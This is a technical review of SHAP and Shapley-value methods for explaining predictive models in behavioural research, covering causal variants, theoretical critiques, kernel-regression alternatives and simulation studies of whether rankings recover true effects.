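In the earlier example of a model that predicts depression from stress alone, marginal SHAP gave stress +2 and sleep problems 0, while conditional SHAP gave them +1.4 and +0.6. Causal Shapley values match one or the other, depending on the causal relation between stress and sleep problems.

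| Causal relation | Stress | Sleep problems |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep problems cause stress | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| Stress causes sleep problems | +2 | 0 |
| Something else causes both | +2 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | +1.4 | +0.6 |

Heskes and colleagues constructed such cases so that the two predictors had the same joint distribution in all of them. The researcher therefore has to supply the causal relation. The method requires a partial causal order of the predictors, but not a complete causal graph. Where several predictors share a place in the order, the researcher must also say whether their correlations come from a common cause or from mutual influence. For thirty questionnaire scales, a researcher might put personality before stress and stress before symptoms, but many psychologists would dispute parts of any such order.

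Heskes and colleagues illustrated the method with boosted trees that predicted daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. from the date and the weather. They assumed that the season affects the weather and that the predictors follow a multivariate normal distribution. The model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each of two days, one in October and one in December, when the temperature was about 13 degrees. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, attributing them mostly to temperature. The causal values also attributed part of the predictions to the season, and reflected that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. This explanation is more natural, but there were no true values to compare it with, and the researchers call for studies with users.

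Causal Shapley values also describe effects on the model's prediction, which can differ from effects on the outcome. In the questionnaire example, the model computes G − C, so setting C while G stays fixed changes the prediction. C therefore gets credit although it has no effect on depression. Martin and Haufe showed this with simulated patients who ate breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both carbohydrates and diabetes raised the measured glucose, so a model had to adjust the glucose level for breakfast. Both ordinary and causal Shapley values made a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes.

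*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns the causal graph from the data using the PC algorithm. This algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent once some set of the others is held constant, then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each link. Causal SHAP fills in unknown predictors according to this graph and multiplies each predictor's SHAP value by its share of the estimated causal effects on the outcome. It then rescales the SHAP values so that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline.

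The method assumes that no unmeasured variable influences the data, so it does not cover the examples of sleeping pills and discounts. It also assumes linear relations between the predictors when it fills in unknown values. Even if both assumptions hold, the data may not determine the direction of some links, such as the one between stress and sleep problems.

Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on two simulated datasets. In one, smoking and stress increased both coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, but coffee had no effect on that risk. KernelSHAP gave coffee a value of 1.95 and Causal SHAP gave it zero. As a benchmark for the other predictors, the researchers used SHAP values from a model that contained only real causes. The benchmark for smoking was 5.22. Causal SHAP gave 5.35 and KernelSHAP gave 3.24. In the other dataset, sleep duration affected cardiovascular risk only through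 body mass index. Its benchmark was 3.64, and Causal SHAP gave 2.24 while KernelSHAP gave 0.32. Causal SHAP clearly improved on KernelSHAP, but the simulations had no unmeasured common causes and the relations were linear, as the method assumes.

The tests on two real medical datasets are much weaker evidence. The researchers added predictors to a model in order of importance and measured how well it classified patients. The average AUC was 0.859 for Causal SHAP and 0.855 for KernelSHAP on irritable bowel syndrome data, and 0.627 and 0.626 respectively on colorectal cancer data. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Also, any predictor that improves classification does well on this test, whether or not it is a cause.

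Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley) to deal with suppressors. It measures how much observing one predictor changes the expected outcome after someone has set the others by intervention:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × ( E[ Y | xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ] )

In the questionnaire example, setting G by intervention cuts its links to depression and to C. The imposed score carries no information about depression, so C has nothing to correct and gets a value of zero. Martin and Haufe proved that a predictor always gets zero if the causal graph implies that it is unrelated to the outcome.

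The method requires a known causal graph and assumes there are no hidden common causes. It describes the relation between predictors and outcome in the population, so it does not explain a particular kernel regression, and its values need not add up to the gap between a prediction and the baseline. It is also impractical for a long survey. For each predictor, the method fits two models for every possible set of the other predictors, and with thirty predictors there are about 537 million such sets. Martin and Haufe acknowledge this limit and did not test approximations.

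The cc-Shapley paper tested its main idea on 3,000 random linear systems, using an algorithm that learns the causal graph from data with non-normal errors. When a second variable was mainly a common effect of the first variable and the target, observing it usually changed the first variable's coefficient considerably, but setting it by intervention did not. A second test used measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations were already known. For two of the proteins, ordinary Shapley values departed from the simple association with the target protein, while cc-Shapley values stayed closer to it. This would be expected if cc-Shapley removes a false association, but the data contained no true importance values to confirm it.

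The table compares the methods on the questionnaire example, using average absolute values for normally distributed variables and the perfect model G − C. It includes do-Shapley, an earlier method that Martin and Haufe discuss, which divides up only the effect that interventions have on the outcome itself.

| Method | Questionnaire score G | Tendency to agree C |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 1.13 | 0.80 |
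| Conditional SHAP | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.63 | 0 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |

Causal SHAP has no row because neither predictor causes depression, so its formula would divide by zero. Martin and Haufe consider do-Shapley unsuited to problems in which the outcome causes the predictors, because it identifies no predictor as relevant. This objection is fair for a clinician who wants to detect depression, since G is informative. But for someone who wants to reduce depression, do-Shapley's two zeros are correct, and cc-Shapley would still rank the questionnaire score first.

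### Exploratory research

Vowels (2024), in *Trying to outrun causality with machine learning* (*Psychological Methods*), argues that behavioural researchers need to consider causal structure even when they only want to find variables worth studying, a case in which many would say they don't need a causal graph. Causal structure determines which predictors a model needs, so a ranking can hide the variables that an exploratory study is supposed to find. Vowels discloses that he had used explanation methods for such exploration himself.

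In a preprint of the article, Vowels (2022) simulated 10,000 observations of an outcome and eight predictors, all strongly correlated with it. One predictor, X, had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome and a large causal effect on it, entirely through another predictor, D. With all eight predictors in the model, a linear regression gave X a coefficient near zero. X also ranked outside the top three by KernelSHAP values for a neural network. In a random forest, SHAP importance was very low for every predictor except one, a variable caused by the outcome. X became important in the regression and the neural network only after Vowels removed both D and the variable caused by the outcome. A researcher who used the ranking from all eight predictors to choose variables for further study would have dropped X.

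Part of this objection concerns marginal SHAP. Conditional SHAP would have given X some credit because X is correlated with D. But it would also give credit to correlated predictors that have no effect, so the researcher would find more real causes but also more false leads.

Vowels recommends two alternatives for exploration, mutual information and causal discovery. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another and, unlike a correlation, can detect curved relations. Because it is calculated separately for each predictor, a mediator cannot hide a cause, but it can miss predictors that are informative only in combination, such as the two coin flips described earlier. Causal discovery uses methods such as the PC algorithm. On data from his simulation, the algorithm recovered most of the graph, but it left some directions open and attached one link to the wrong variable.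 Its output also depends heavily on the false-positive rate the researcher chooses.

Others see a use for rankings at this stage. Carriero and colleagues, who reject the causal reading, list hypothesis generation among the legitimate reasons for explaining a model, and Ragodos and colleagues recommended the same use after reviewing business papers. Vowels's simulation does not refute this view, because a hypothesis can be worth testing even if the method that suggested it is unreliable. If the subscription company had run experiments on the three top-ranked predictors, it would have learned that discounts slightly increase renewals, the opposite of what SHAP suggested, and that advertising has no effect on them.

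The simulation is a stronger argument against using a ranking to rule variables out. In the survey example, marginal SHAP would give family support no credit, although raising it by one standard deviation would raise life satisfaction by 3 points. A researcher can add highly ranked predictors to a list of candidates, but should not remove family support from the list because its SHAP bar is short.

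## The view that Shapley values are the wrong summary

Some critics object to the Shapley formula itself, rather than to the value functions or causal graphs that researchers use with it. They argue that a rule for dividing joint earnings does not suit what people want explanations for, even when the predictors are independent, so that marginal and conditional SHAP agree. Some of their examples show that a SHAP ranking can miss important information, while others mainly show that SHAP values fail at a task they were never designed for.

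### Axioms for sharing a payoff

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, criticise the linearity axiom in particular. They see little meaning in adding two games together, and quote game theorists who called the axiom "mathematically convenient". Yet without linearity, the Shapley value would not be the only rule that satisfies the remaining axioms. Another would give nothing to predictors that never add anything and divide the total equally among the others.

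Dividing a linear model's prediction equally among its predictors would be useless, since strong and weak predictors would get the same share. Kumar and colleagues point out that Shapley values do divide the prediction equally when a model multiplies its predictors, if those predictors are independent with a mean of zero. The expected prediction then stays at zero until all the predictors are known, so each gets an equal share. Take f = x₁x₂ for a person with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.1. The prediction is 0.3 and each predictor gets 0.15. But adding 0.1 to x₂ would double the prediction, while adding 0.1 to x₁ would raise it by a thirtieth.

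Dividing the credit equally between the two predictors is reasonable, because neither can move the prediction away from zero without the other, but the equal split is a bad guide to which predictor to change. This is relevant to kernel regression because a Gaussian kernel is a product of similarity factors, one for each predictor.

Under conditional SHAP, the shares also depend on how many variables represent the same thing. In the earlier depression example, stress had a SHAP value of 3.5 and poor sleep 2.5. If the researcher adds an exact copy of the sleep score to the explanation, then under Kumar and colleagues' formulas stress gets 3.33 and each sleep score gets 1.33. The predictions are unchanged, but each sleep score now has only about half the original value, and the two together total 2.67 instead of 2.5. A researcher who splits one construct into several overlapping subscales can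 therefore lower its rank. Adding up the subscales' values mostly corrects this, but not exactly.

Another objection draws on research on everyday explanations, which suggests that people want to know why one thing happened rather than a specific alternative. SHAP values instead explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, which may not be the prediction for any actual person. If the model predicts a satisfaction score of 10 for half the students and 30 for the rest, the average is 20, a score it predicts for no one. Researchers can partly fix this by choosing background data that suit the comparison, for example by using only students who are satisfied with their lives. Even then, the SHAP value averages over every order in which one could learn the student's scores, including orders that nobody is interested in.

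Kumar and colleagues also show that a SHAP value can be misleading about how to change a prediction. Their example has one predictor, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The average prediction is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2 and therefore a SHAP value of +2. The curve peaks at x = 1, so any change in x would lower this person's prediction, but they might conclude from the SHAP value that a higher x would raise it.

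Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another study, managers judged a model useful as soon as they saw that some of its top features matched their intuitions. Psychologists who see loneliness ranked first may be just as easily reassured. Comparing several explanation methods offers limited protection. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so methods that share those axioms may agree for that reason alone.

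### What one person's SHAP values can reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned the problem with the curve into a general theorem that covers every complete and linear method, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. A linear method, in their sense, treats each predictor separately if the model is a sum of separate functions of the predictors.

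Suppose someone wants to use a student's SHAP value for sleep to decide whether the model's prediction rises or falls as sleep increases slightly. Any rule for deciding has two success rates, one for recognising a rising prediction and one for recognising a falling one, each measured on the model that the rule handles least well. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both. By the theorem, the two rates cannot add up to more than 100% for any rule based only on the SHAP value, so no such rule can beat guessing.

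The reason is easiest to see when sleep is the only predictor. By completeness, the SHAP value then equals the student's prediction minus the average prediction. If the student sleeps seven hours, we can leave the curve unchanged near seven hours and bend it elsewhere to give the average, and hence the SHAP value, any value we choose. A rising curve and a falling curve can therefore have the same SHAP value. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same construction works with more predictors.

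The theorem assumes that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood in question, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour near the student with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Many neural networks meet this second condition. Gaussian kernel regression does not meet it exactly, because its function is so smooth that its shape on any small interval determines its shape everywhere, but with enough training data and a light penalty it can come very close to such functions. Any protection therefore comes mainly from the bandwidth and the penalty, and the theorem does not quantify it.

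Bilodeau and colleagues also considered average performance instead of the worst case. They used simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. When the mean of xⁿ in the background data was between 0.5 and 1, the SHAP value at x = 1 had a different sign from the slope with a probability between 25% and 50%.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded whether raising it increased the prediction. SHAP values predicted the direction of the change little better than chance. On simple tabular data, methods that describe how the model behaves near a person's input values, such as calculating its slope there, could do better. On images, every method was close to chance. The experiments did not include kernel regressions, which are often smoother than neural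 networks.

This leaves several uses of SHAP intact. For linear models, the SHAP value and the person's distance from the mean together give the exact slope. The theorem concerns conclusions drawn from one person's value, whereas a dependence plot for 300 students shows much more about the function's shape. SHAP values also still correctly divide the gap between a prediction and the baseline.

A researcher who wants to know how the model responds to a change in an input can make the change and compute a new prediction, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This is easy with a kernel regression. For example, lowering every student's loneliness score by five points requires one new prediction per student. The results show how the model's predictions change, but not how the students themselves would respond if they were less lonely.

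### Predictors that cannot change the prediction

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of predictors guarantees a prediction if everyone with the same values on those predictors must get that prediction. A predictor is relevant if it belongs to at least one guaranteeing set from which no predictor can be removed without losing the guarantee. In a decision tree with four yes/no predictors, they found that the one irrelevant predictor had the largest absolute Shapley value.

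Related papers extend the criticism. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes cases where a relevant predictor has a Shapley value of exactly zero while an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant predictors can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

A revised version of the first article, *Explainability is Not a Game* in *Communications of the ACM*, has an example that one can work through by hand. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student does:

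| | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other student, non-urban home | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Other student, urban home | 0 | 7 | 0 |

All twelve combinations of honours status, home and field are equally common, so the average prediction is 1.42. The model predicts 1 for an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, as it does for every honours student, whatever their home or field. Yet this student's SHAP values are 0 for honours status, +0.08 for home and −0.5 for field.

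Honours status gets a Shapley value of zero because its contributions cancel over all the orders in which the features can be learned. Learning it first lowers the expected prediction from 1.42 to 1, but learning it after finding out that the student is in the sciences raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. Honours status therefore matters a good deal to this prediction, despite its value of zero.

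One reply is that Shapley values measure something else, namely each feature's share of the gap between 1 and 1.42. The field of study does help to explain that gap, because science students have lower predictions on average. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they trace many apparent failures to choices that researchers left unstated. But even if researchers stated the value function, readers would not learn from it that this particular zero came from cancellation.

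A stronger reply about rankings is that the example explains only one student. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over all twelve combinations gives 1.22 for field, 0.47 for honours status and 0.25 for home. This is a sensible description of the table, in which the largest predictions all belong to arts students.

The logical definition also works poorly for regression. In a Gaussian kernel regression, changing any score usually changes the prediction at least slightly, so guaranteeing the exact prediction usually requires fixing every score. All thirty scales would then count as relevant, and the researcher would have no ranking. One could instead require the prediction to stay within, say, one point, but the result would depend on the tolerance.

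### A predictor that matters and always gets zero

Cancellation can also affect everyone in a population at once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined whether researchers can safely discard a predictor whose average absolute SHAP value is zero. They constructed a population with two predictors whose values form a ring when plotted against each other, with nobody in the middle or the corners. The model's predictions around the ring depend on the first predictor, but that predictor's marginal SHAP value is zero for every person.

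They found the example with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints. They divided the plane into a grid and used the program to choose a prediction for each cell. The program maximised the difference between the predictions for two cells with the same value on the second predictor, while keeping the first predictor's SHAP value at zero on the ring.

A smaller ring with four equally common types of people shows how this works. The table gives the model's predictions, with brackets around combinations that do not occur.

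| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | (−3) | 1 | (−3) |
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | (3) | −1 | (3) |

For every real person, the prediction is simply −x₁. Now take the person with x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0, whose prediction is 1. The baseline is 0. If one knows only x₁, marginal SHAP fills in x₂ from the whole sample, where it is 0 for half the people and −1 or 1 for a quarter each. The expected prediction is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1. If one knows only x₂, it is 0. The SHAP values are therefore

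φ₁ = ½ [ (−1 − 0) + (1 − 0) ] = 0

φ₂ = ½ [ (0 − 0) + (1 − (−1)) ] = 1

The first predictor also gets zero for the other three types. In the ranking, its bar has length 0 and the second predictor's bar has length 0.5, although the first predictor alone determines every real prediction. The data do not constrain predictions at off-support points, so one can choose those predictions to cancel the first predictor's influence on the ring. Conditional SHAP, which ignores those points, gives the first predictor a bar of length 0.5 and the second a bar of length 0.

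An ordinary kernel regression is unlikely to behave like this. A Gaussian kernel regression with a bandwidth of 1 and no penalty, fitted to the four types, predicts 0.61 at the corners where the table has −3, and −0.61 where the table has 3. For the person with a prediction of 1, the Shapley values are then 0.90 for the first predictor and 0.10 for the second. The counterexample proves that a predictor with a short bar is not always dispensable, but it does not show how often researchers will be misled.

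Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a remedy based on the extended support, which consists of every combination of scores that occur individually. In the small example it includes all nine cells. They prove that a predictor's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model's predictions there do not depend on that predictor.

In the proof, the SHAP value is a weighted average of expected predictions with the predictor known, minus a weighted average with it unknown. The second average cannot depend on the predictor, so if the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the first cannot depend on it either. The researchers show that this can happen only if the model ignores the predictor on the extended support.

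The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. The researcher keeps the fitted model but randomly reassigns the loneliness scores among the students, then the sleep scores, and so on. The shuffled students serve both as background data and as the people whose predictions SHAP explains. The researcher then averages the absolute values as usual. In the small example, both bars are now 0.5 long, so the first predictor no longer looks irrelevant.

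The second predictor still has a bar of 0.5, although dropping it would not change any real person's prediction. A bar of zero after shuffling means that the model does not need the predictor, but a long bar does not show that the model needs it, because the bar may reflect only what the model does with impossible combinations.

The guarantee is weak for bars that are short but not zero. Suppose the predictions lie between 0 and 1, there are d predictors, and a predictor's bar after shuffling has length ε. Then some function that ignores that predictor has a mean squared difference from the model of less than d²ε, which is 900ε with thirty predictors. But a function that always predicts 0.5 has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the result is informative only if the bar is shorter than about 0.0003. If the model's predictions spanned 30 points of life satisfaction, this would be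 less than a hundredth of a point.

A similar theorem covers KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error. It holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly. Researchers still have to turn off the software's default selection of ten predictors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say there are better ways to eliminate predictors, and offer shuffling as a correction for those who already use SHAP this way.

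### What shuffling costs in a kernel model

Shuffling removes all correlation between the predictors, so most shuffled students resemble nobody in the training data. For these students, a Gaussian kernel regression with centred outcomes predicts values close to the mean. Hainmueller and Hazlett, in *Kernel Regularized Least Squares*, regard this as an advantage because it prevents the extreme extrapolations of a linear model. It is a problem for a shuffled SHAP analysis, however, because the predictions have little variation left to explain.

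In an extreme case, thirty standardised scales all measure the same thing without error, so every real student has thirty identical scores. The researcher uses the bandwidth that Hainmueller and Hazlett recommend, for which 2ℓ² equals the number of predictors. A shuffled student has thirty unrelated scores, which average close to zero. Even the most similar real student possible would have a similarity of only about 0.38 to this shuffled student. If predictions for real students rise linearly with the common score, predictions for shuffled students vary only about 7% as much.

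All thirty bars would therefore be very short. A researcher could drop any single scale, because the others contain the same information, but dropping every scale below a fixed threshold might remove all of them, and with them everything the model had learned. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' bound does not prevent this, because it limits the error over shuffled students instead of real ones. Real surveys are less extreme, but the more strongly the scales correlate, the less a shuffled ranking describes the population.

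### What an average of absolute values hides

Even with independent predictors and no off-support points, two very different models can produce the same ranking. Suppose x₁ is 1 for employees who work in a team and −1 for those who work alone, and x₂ is 1 for those who prefer company and −1 for those who prefer solitude. The four combinations are equally common. One model predicts job satisfaction as x₁x₂, so people are satisfied when their work suits them. Another predicts ½x₁ + ½x₂.

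In the first model, knowing one predictor leaves the expected prediction at zero, so each predictor gets half of the final prediction, or ±0.5. In the second model, the linear formula also gives each predictor ±0.5, so the bars are identical.

| Result for team work (x₁) | x₁x₂ | ½x₁ + ½x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the SHAP bar | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average change in the prediction when x₁ goes from −1 to 1 | 0 | +1 |
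| The same change for individual employees | +2 for half, −2 for half | +1 for everyone |

The bar chart correctly shows that the first model relies on x₁, but an employer who relied on the chart could not tell whether the model favours team work for everyone or only for those who like company. A beeswarm plot would show the difference. Employees in teams would appear on both sides of zero for x₁x₂, but all on the right for the sum. Readers cannot see this difference in papers that publish only the ranking.

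### Slopes, bandwidths and curves

Kernel regression offers alternatives to SHAP that do not require dividing up a prediction. Hainmueller and Hazlett developed one set of them for social scientists. Their method, kernel regularized least squares, is kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel, standardised variables and an automatic choice of settings. They compute the slope of the fitted function for each predictor at each person's scores, using the derivative given at the start of the report, and then average over the n people in the sample:

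average slope of predictor j = (1/n) Σₘ Σᵢ αᵢ k(xₘ, xᵢ) (xᵢⱼ − xₘⱼ) / ℓ²

The result has the same units as a linear regression coefficient, and Hainmueller and Hazlett also derive standard errors for it. When they simulated data with a linear relation, these were on average only 14% larger than those of ordinary regression. The slopes are better than SHAP values for showing how the prediction responds to a small change. In the example with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.1, the slopes of x₁x₂ are 0.1 and 3, which correctly identifies x₂ as the predictor more worth changing. Calculating the slopes also doesn't require hybrid people.

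If a predictor raises the prediction for some people and lowers it for others, the average slope may be close to zero and hide the interaction. Hainmueller and Hazlett therefore recommend a histogram of the individual slopes, which would show the two groups separately. For yes/no predictors, they replace the slope with the difference between two predictions, one with the predictor set to 1 for everyone and one with it set to 0. A slope also describes only the effect of very small changes in a predictor. At the peak of Kumar and colleagues' curve, the slope is zero, although raising x by 1 would halve the prediction.

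The bandwidths themselves can serve as a measure if the researcher gives each predictor its own:

k(x, x′) = exp( −Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / 2ℓⱼ² )

As the bandwidth ℓⱼ grows, predictor j has less influence on similarity, and in the limit the model ignores it at every point, including combinations of scores that nobody has. A very large bandwidth is therefore better evidence than a SHAP value of zero that the fitted model does not need a predictor. Chau and colleagues' three objections still apply to finite bandwidths, which give no individual explanations, depend on the chosen grid, and are hard to compare across types of predictor.

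Bandwidths are also unsuitable for ranking predictors because they reflect how quickly the function bends as well as how much it changes. A predictor with a strong but straight relation to the outcome can have a larger bandwidth than one with a weak, wavy relation. If two predictors are exact copies, their bandwidths affect the similarity between real people only through the sum 1/ℓ₁² + 1/ℓ₂², so the two bandwidths cannot be estimated separately from the data.

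Researchers who want to see the shape of a relation can draw an effect curve. A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction after setting one predictor to the same value z for everyone:

PDⱼ(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(z, the other scores of person i)

A partial dependence curve plots the marginal value function v(S) for a group that contains only predictor j. It shows, for example, whether predicted life satisfaction levels off after eight hours of sleep, which a bar cannot. But it averages over the same hybrids as marginal SHAP. In the small ring example, the curve rises from −1 to 1 as x₁ increases, while the predictions for real people fall from 1 to −1. The curve also hides interactions. For x₁x₂ it is flat, and only separate curves for each person would show that half rise and half fall.

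An accumulated local effect curve uses fewer off-support points. The researcher groups people with similar scores on a predictor, averages the model's slopes within each group, and adds up these averages from the lowest score to the highest. The slope at four hours of sleep comes only from students who sleep about four hours, with the stress and loneliness scores those students have. For correlated scales, the curve shows the model's response better than partial dependence or a SHAP dependence plot based on marginal values. It does not help when one predictor is an exact copy of another, because even a tiny change to one copy creates a combination that nobody has.

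None of these alternatives shows causal effects by itself. In the earlier questionnaire example, the model predicted depression as G − C, the questionnaire score minus the tendency to agree. The slopes are 1 and −1, both kinds of curve are straight lines with those slopes, and the model would need a finite bandwidth for each predictor. Yet changing either predictor would not change a person's depression. Hainmueller and Hazlett similarly note that a flexible model reduces the bias from ignoring nonlinearity and interactions, but not the bias from unmeasured common causes.

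## Whether a ranking recovers the true order of effects

A SHAP ranking could put predictors in the wrong order even if a survey has no unmeasured common causes and none of its predictors is a suppressor or an effect of the outcome. To find out how often this happens, researchers simulate data from a chosen equation, fit a model, and compare its SHAP values with the effects in the equation. Two such studies reached opposite conclusions about the easiest case, with independent predictors and a linear equation.

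### Opposite results for independent predictors

Ragodos and colleagues, who had reviewed the 150 business papers, generated 100 datasets with 3 to 100 predictors and 100 to 10,000 rows. The predictors were independent and came from the same normal distribution. A linear equation with random whole-number slopes from −10 to 10 determined a yes/no outcome without noise. The models classified 82% to 99% of new cases correctly.

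The researchers then checked how often each person's SHAP values had the same sign as the slopes, how well the order of the SHAP values matched the order of the slopes, and how many of the three predictors with the largest SHAP values were among the three with the steepest slopes. All three measures tended to fall as the number of predictors rose. With more than 20 predictors, the signs generally agreed less than half the time, and the other two measures were low. Ragodos and colleagues concluded that SHAP values fail to show even the direction of an effect.

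The result for signs follows from the linear formula, in which a SHAP value is the slope times the person's distance from the mean. Half of all people are below the mean on a normally distributed predictor, so half of the SHAP values have the opposite sign to the slope even if the model is perfect. The score can drop below 50% because, for slopes of zero, the researchers required a SHAP value smaller than 1% of the person's largest, which a fitted model will rarely produce. If all 21 possible slopes were equally likely and the model never met this requirement, the expected score would be about 48%.

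Part of the fall in top-three agreement is also unavoidable. On average, a random ranking gets 30% of the top three right with ten predictors, but only 3% with a hundred. With a hundred predictors, nine or ten would typically tie for the steepest slope, leaving no unique top three to recover.

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, Cickovic and Serafino found that SHAP and three other explanation methods ranked independent predictors in almost exactly the true order of their effects. They simulated 50,000 rows with 50 predictors and an outcome that was a linear combination of the predictors plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and applied all four explanation methods to each. They compared each ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which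 is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Over 500 repetitions, the correlations clustered near 1 for every method.

The two studies have conflicting results because they tested different rankings. Ragodos and colleagues ranked the predictors separately for each person. Cickovic and Serafino compared one ranking per model with the true order. They do not describe how they combined SHAP values across people, but the usual method is to average the absolute values.

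An example with three independent, standardised predictors shows how much this matters. One person scores 0.2, −1 and 1.5 on them.

| Predictor | True slope | This person's SHAP value | Average absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 1.6 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

For this person, A has the smallest contribution although its slope is the steepest, and the rank correlation with the true order is −0.5. Averaging over the sample gives the correct order. Ragodos and colleagues note that average absolute SHAP values can rank predictors differently from their slopes unless the predictors are identically distributed. The predictors in their 100 datasets were identically distributed, so a ranking of averages should have done well wherever the model was accurate. Their results are a good reason not to infer effects from one student's SHAP values, but they provide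 little evidence about the bar charts that behavioural researchers publish.

### Reading slopes instead of SHAP values

Ragodos and colleagues also proposed correcting each SHAP value by dividing it by the person's distance from the mean, which gives the exact slope for a linear model. They tested this on simulated loan applications with ten characteristics, some of which depended on others. A neural network predicted approval with an AUC of 0.93. The correction raised the average rank agreement from near zero to about 0.6 and improved the signs for most characteristics, but worsened them for being married and having a cosigner.

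One of the simulated applicants, John, shows which errors the correction can remove. Late payments lower the chance of approval, yet John's largest positive SHAP value was for late payments. The positive sign is correct because he had none, which is fewer than average. John was also married, which slightly raises the chance of approval in the true equation, but his SHAP value for marriage was negative. A married person is above the mean on a yes/no variable, so John's distance from the mean cannot explain the negative sign. The network had probably not learned the small positive effect of marriage.

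Dividing the SHAP value by the distance from the mean is unreliable for a curved function. At the peak of Kumar and colleagues' curve, the result is 2, although the slope there is zero. For people close to the mean, the divisor is almost zero, so small errors in the SHAP value cause very large errors in the result. A dependence plot avoids both problems, because it shows how the SHAP values rise or fall between people with slightly different scores. For a kernel regression, one can also compute the slopes directly.

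Reading slopes in either way answers the objections about signs and individual rankings, but not the objections to the model. After dividing the SHAP values, Ragodos and colleagues compared networks with AUCs of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99. Agreement with the true slopes improved with accuracy, but was imperfect even at 0.99. It also improved considerably when they made the predictors independent. One model can learn the true slopes better than another that predicts about equally well. A network with two hidden units had almost the same accuracy as one with a hundred (AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99), but its SHAP values identified the steepest slopes more often.

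### Correlated predictors

SHAP takes the fitted model as given, so it does not correct errors in how the model divides effects between correlated predictors. If the model has assigned the effect of poverty to crime, the SHAP values will reflect that error. *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* (2025) describes its SHAP ranking as "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity" because SHAP averages over all the orders in which predictors can join the model, but this averaging does not remove the error.

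In the second part of their simulation, Cickovic and Serafino used correlated predictors. Most correlations were weak, with a median absolute size of about 0.20, and a few were stronger. The median rank correlation with the true order of effects fell, typically to between 0.3 and 0.8, and was negative in some runs. In many runs, predictors with one of the three largest true effects dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while predictors with little or no effect moved up.

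These correlations cover the top ten predictors. Swapping the first and fifth would give a rank correlation of 0.81. Moving the first to the bottom and leaving the others in order would give 0.45. A researcher with a single dataset would not know whether such an error had occurred.

Correlation between predictors should not affect all four models equally. With 50,000 rows and a true relationship that is linear, ordinary linear regression estimates its slopes precisely unless some predictors are nearly identical. Its marginal SHAP ranking should then be nearly correct if the predictors have similar spreads. If its ranking was poor, the cause may have been unequal spreads or a value function that splits credit between correlated predictors. The other three models can predict well and still divide an effect among correlated predictors in ways that do not match the true equation.

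None of the four was a kernel regression, but the effect of a penalty is easy to calculate for kernel ridge regression with a linear kernel, which is the same as linear ridge regression. Suppose two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.8 and true slopes of 1 and 0. With a penalty λ equal to a fifth of the sample size n, the model shrinks the part of the effect that the predictors share to 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2) = 0.9 of its size, and the part that distinguishes them to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. The estimated slopes are

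½ × (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.70

½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.20

The predictor with no effect now has a bar more than a quarter as long as the other's. It would also rank above an independent predictor with a true slope of 0.2, which the penalty reduces to 0.17. With more data, a researcher can usually use a lighter penalty relative to n, which reduces the error. A Gaussian kernel with a large bandwidth behaves similarly.

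When predictors are correlated, the direction of the error in their SHAP scores depends on the model. Salih (2024) warns that when two collinear predictors both correlate with the outcome, SHAP may give only one of them a high score. This can happen with a lasso or a tree. A kernel regression with the same bandwidth for every predictor tends to produce the opposite error, in which a predictor with no effect of its own receives part of the score that belongs to a correlated predictor with a real effect.

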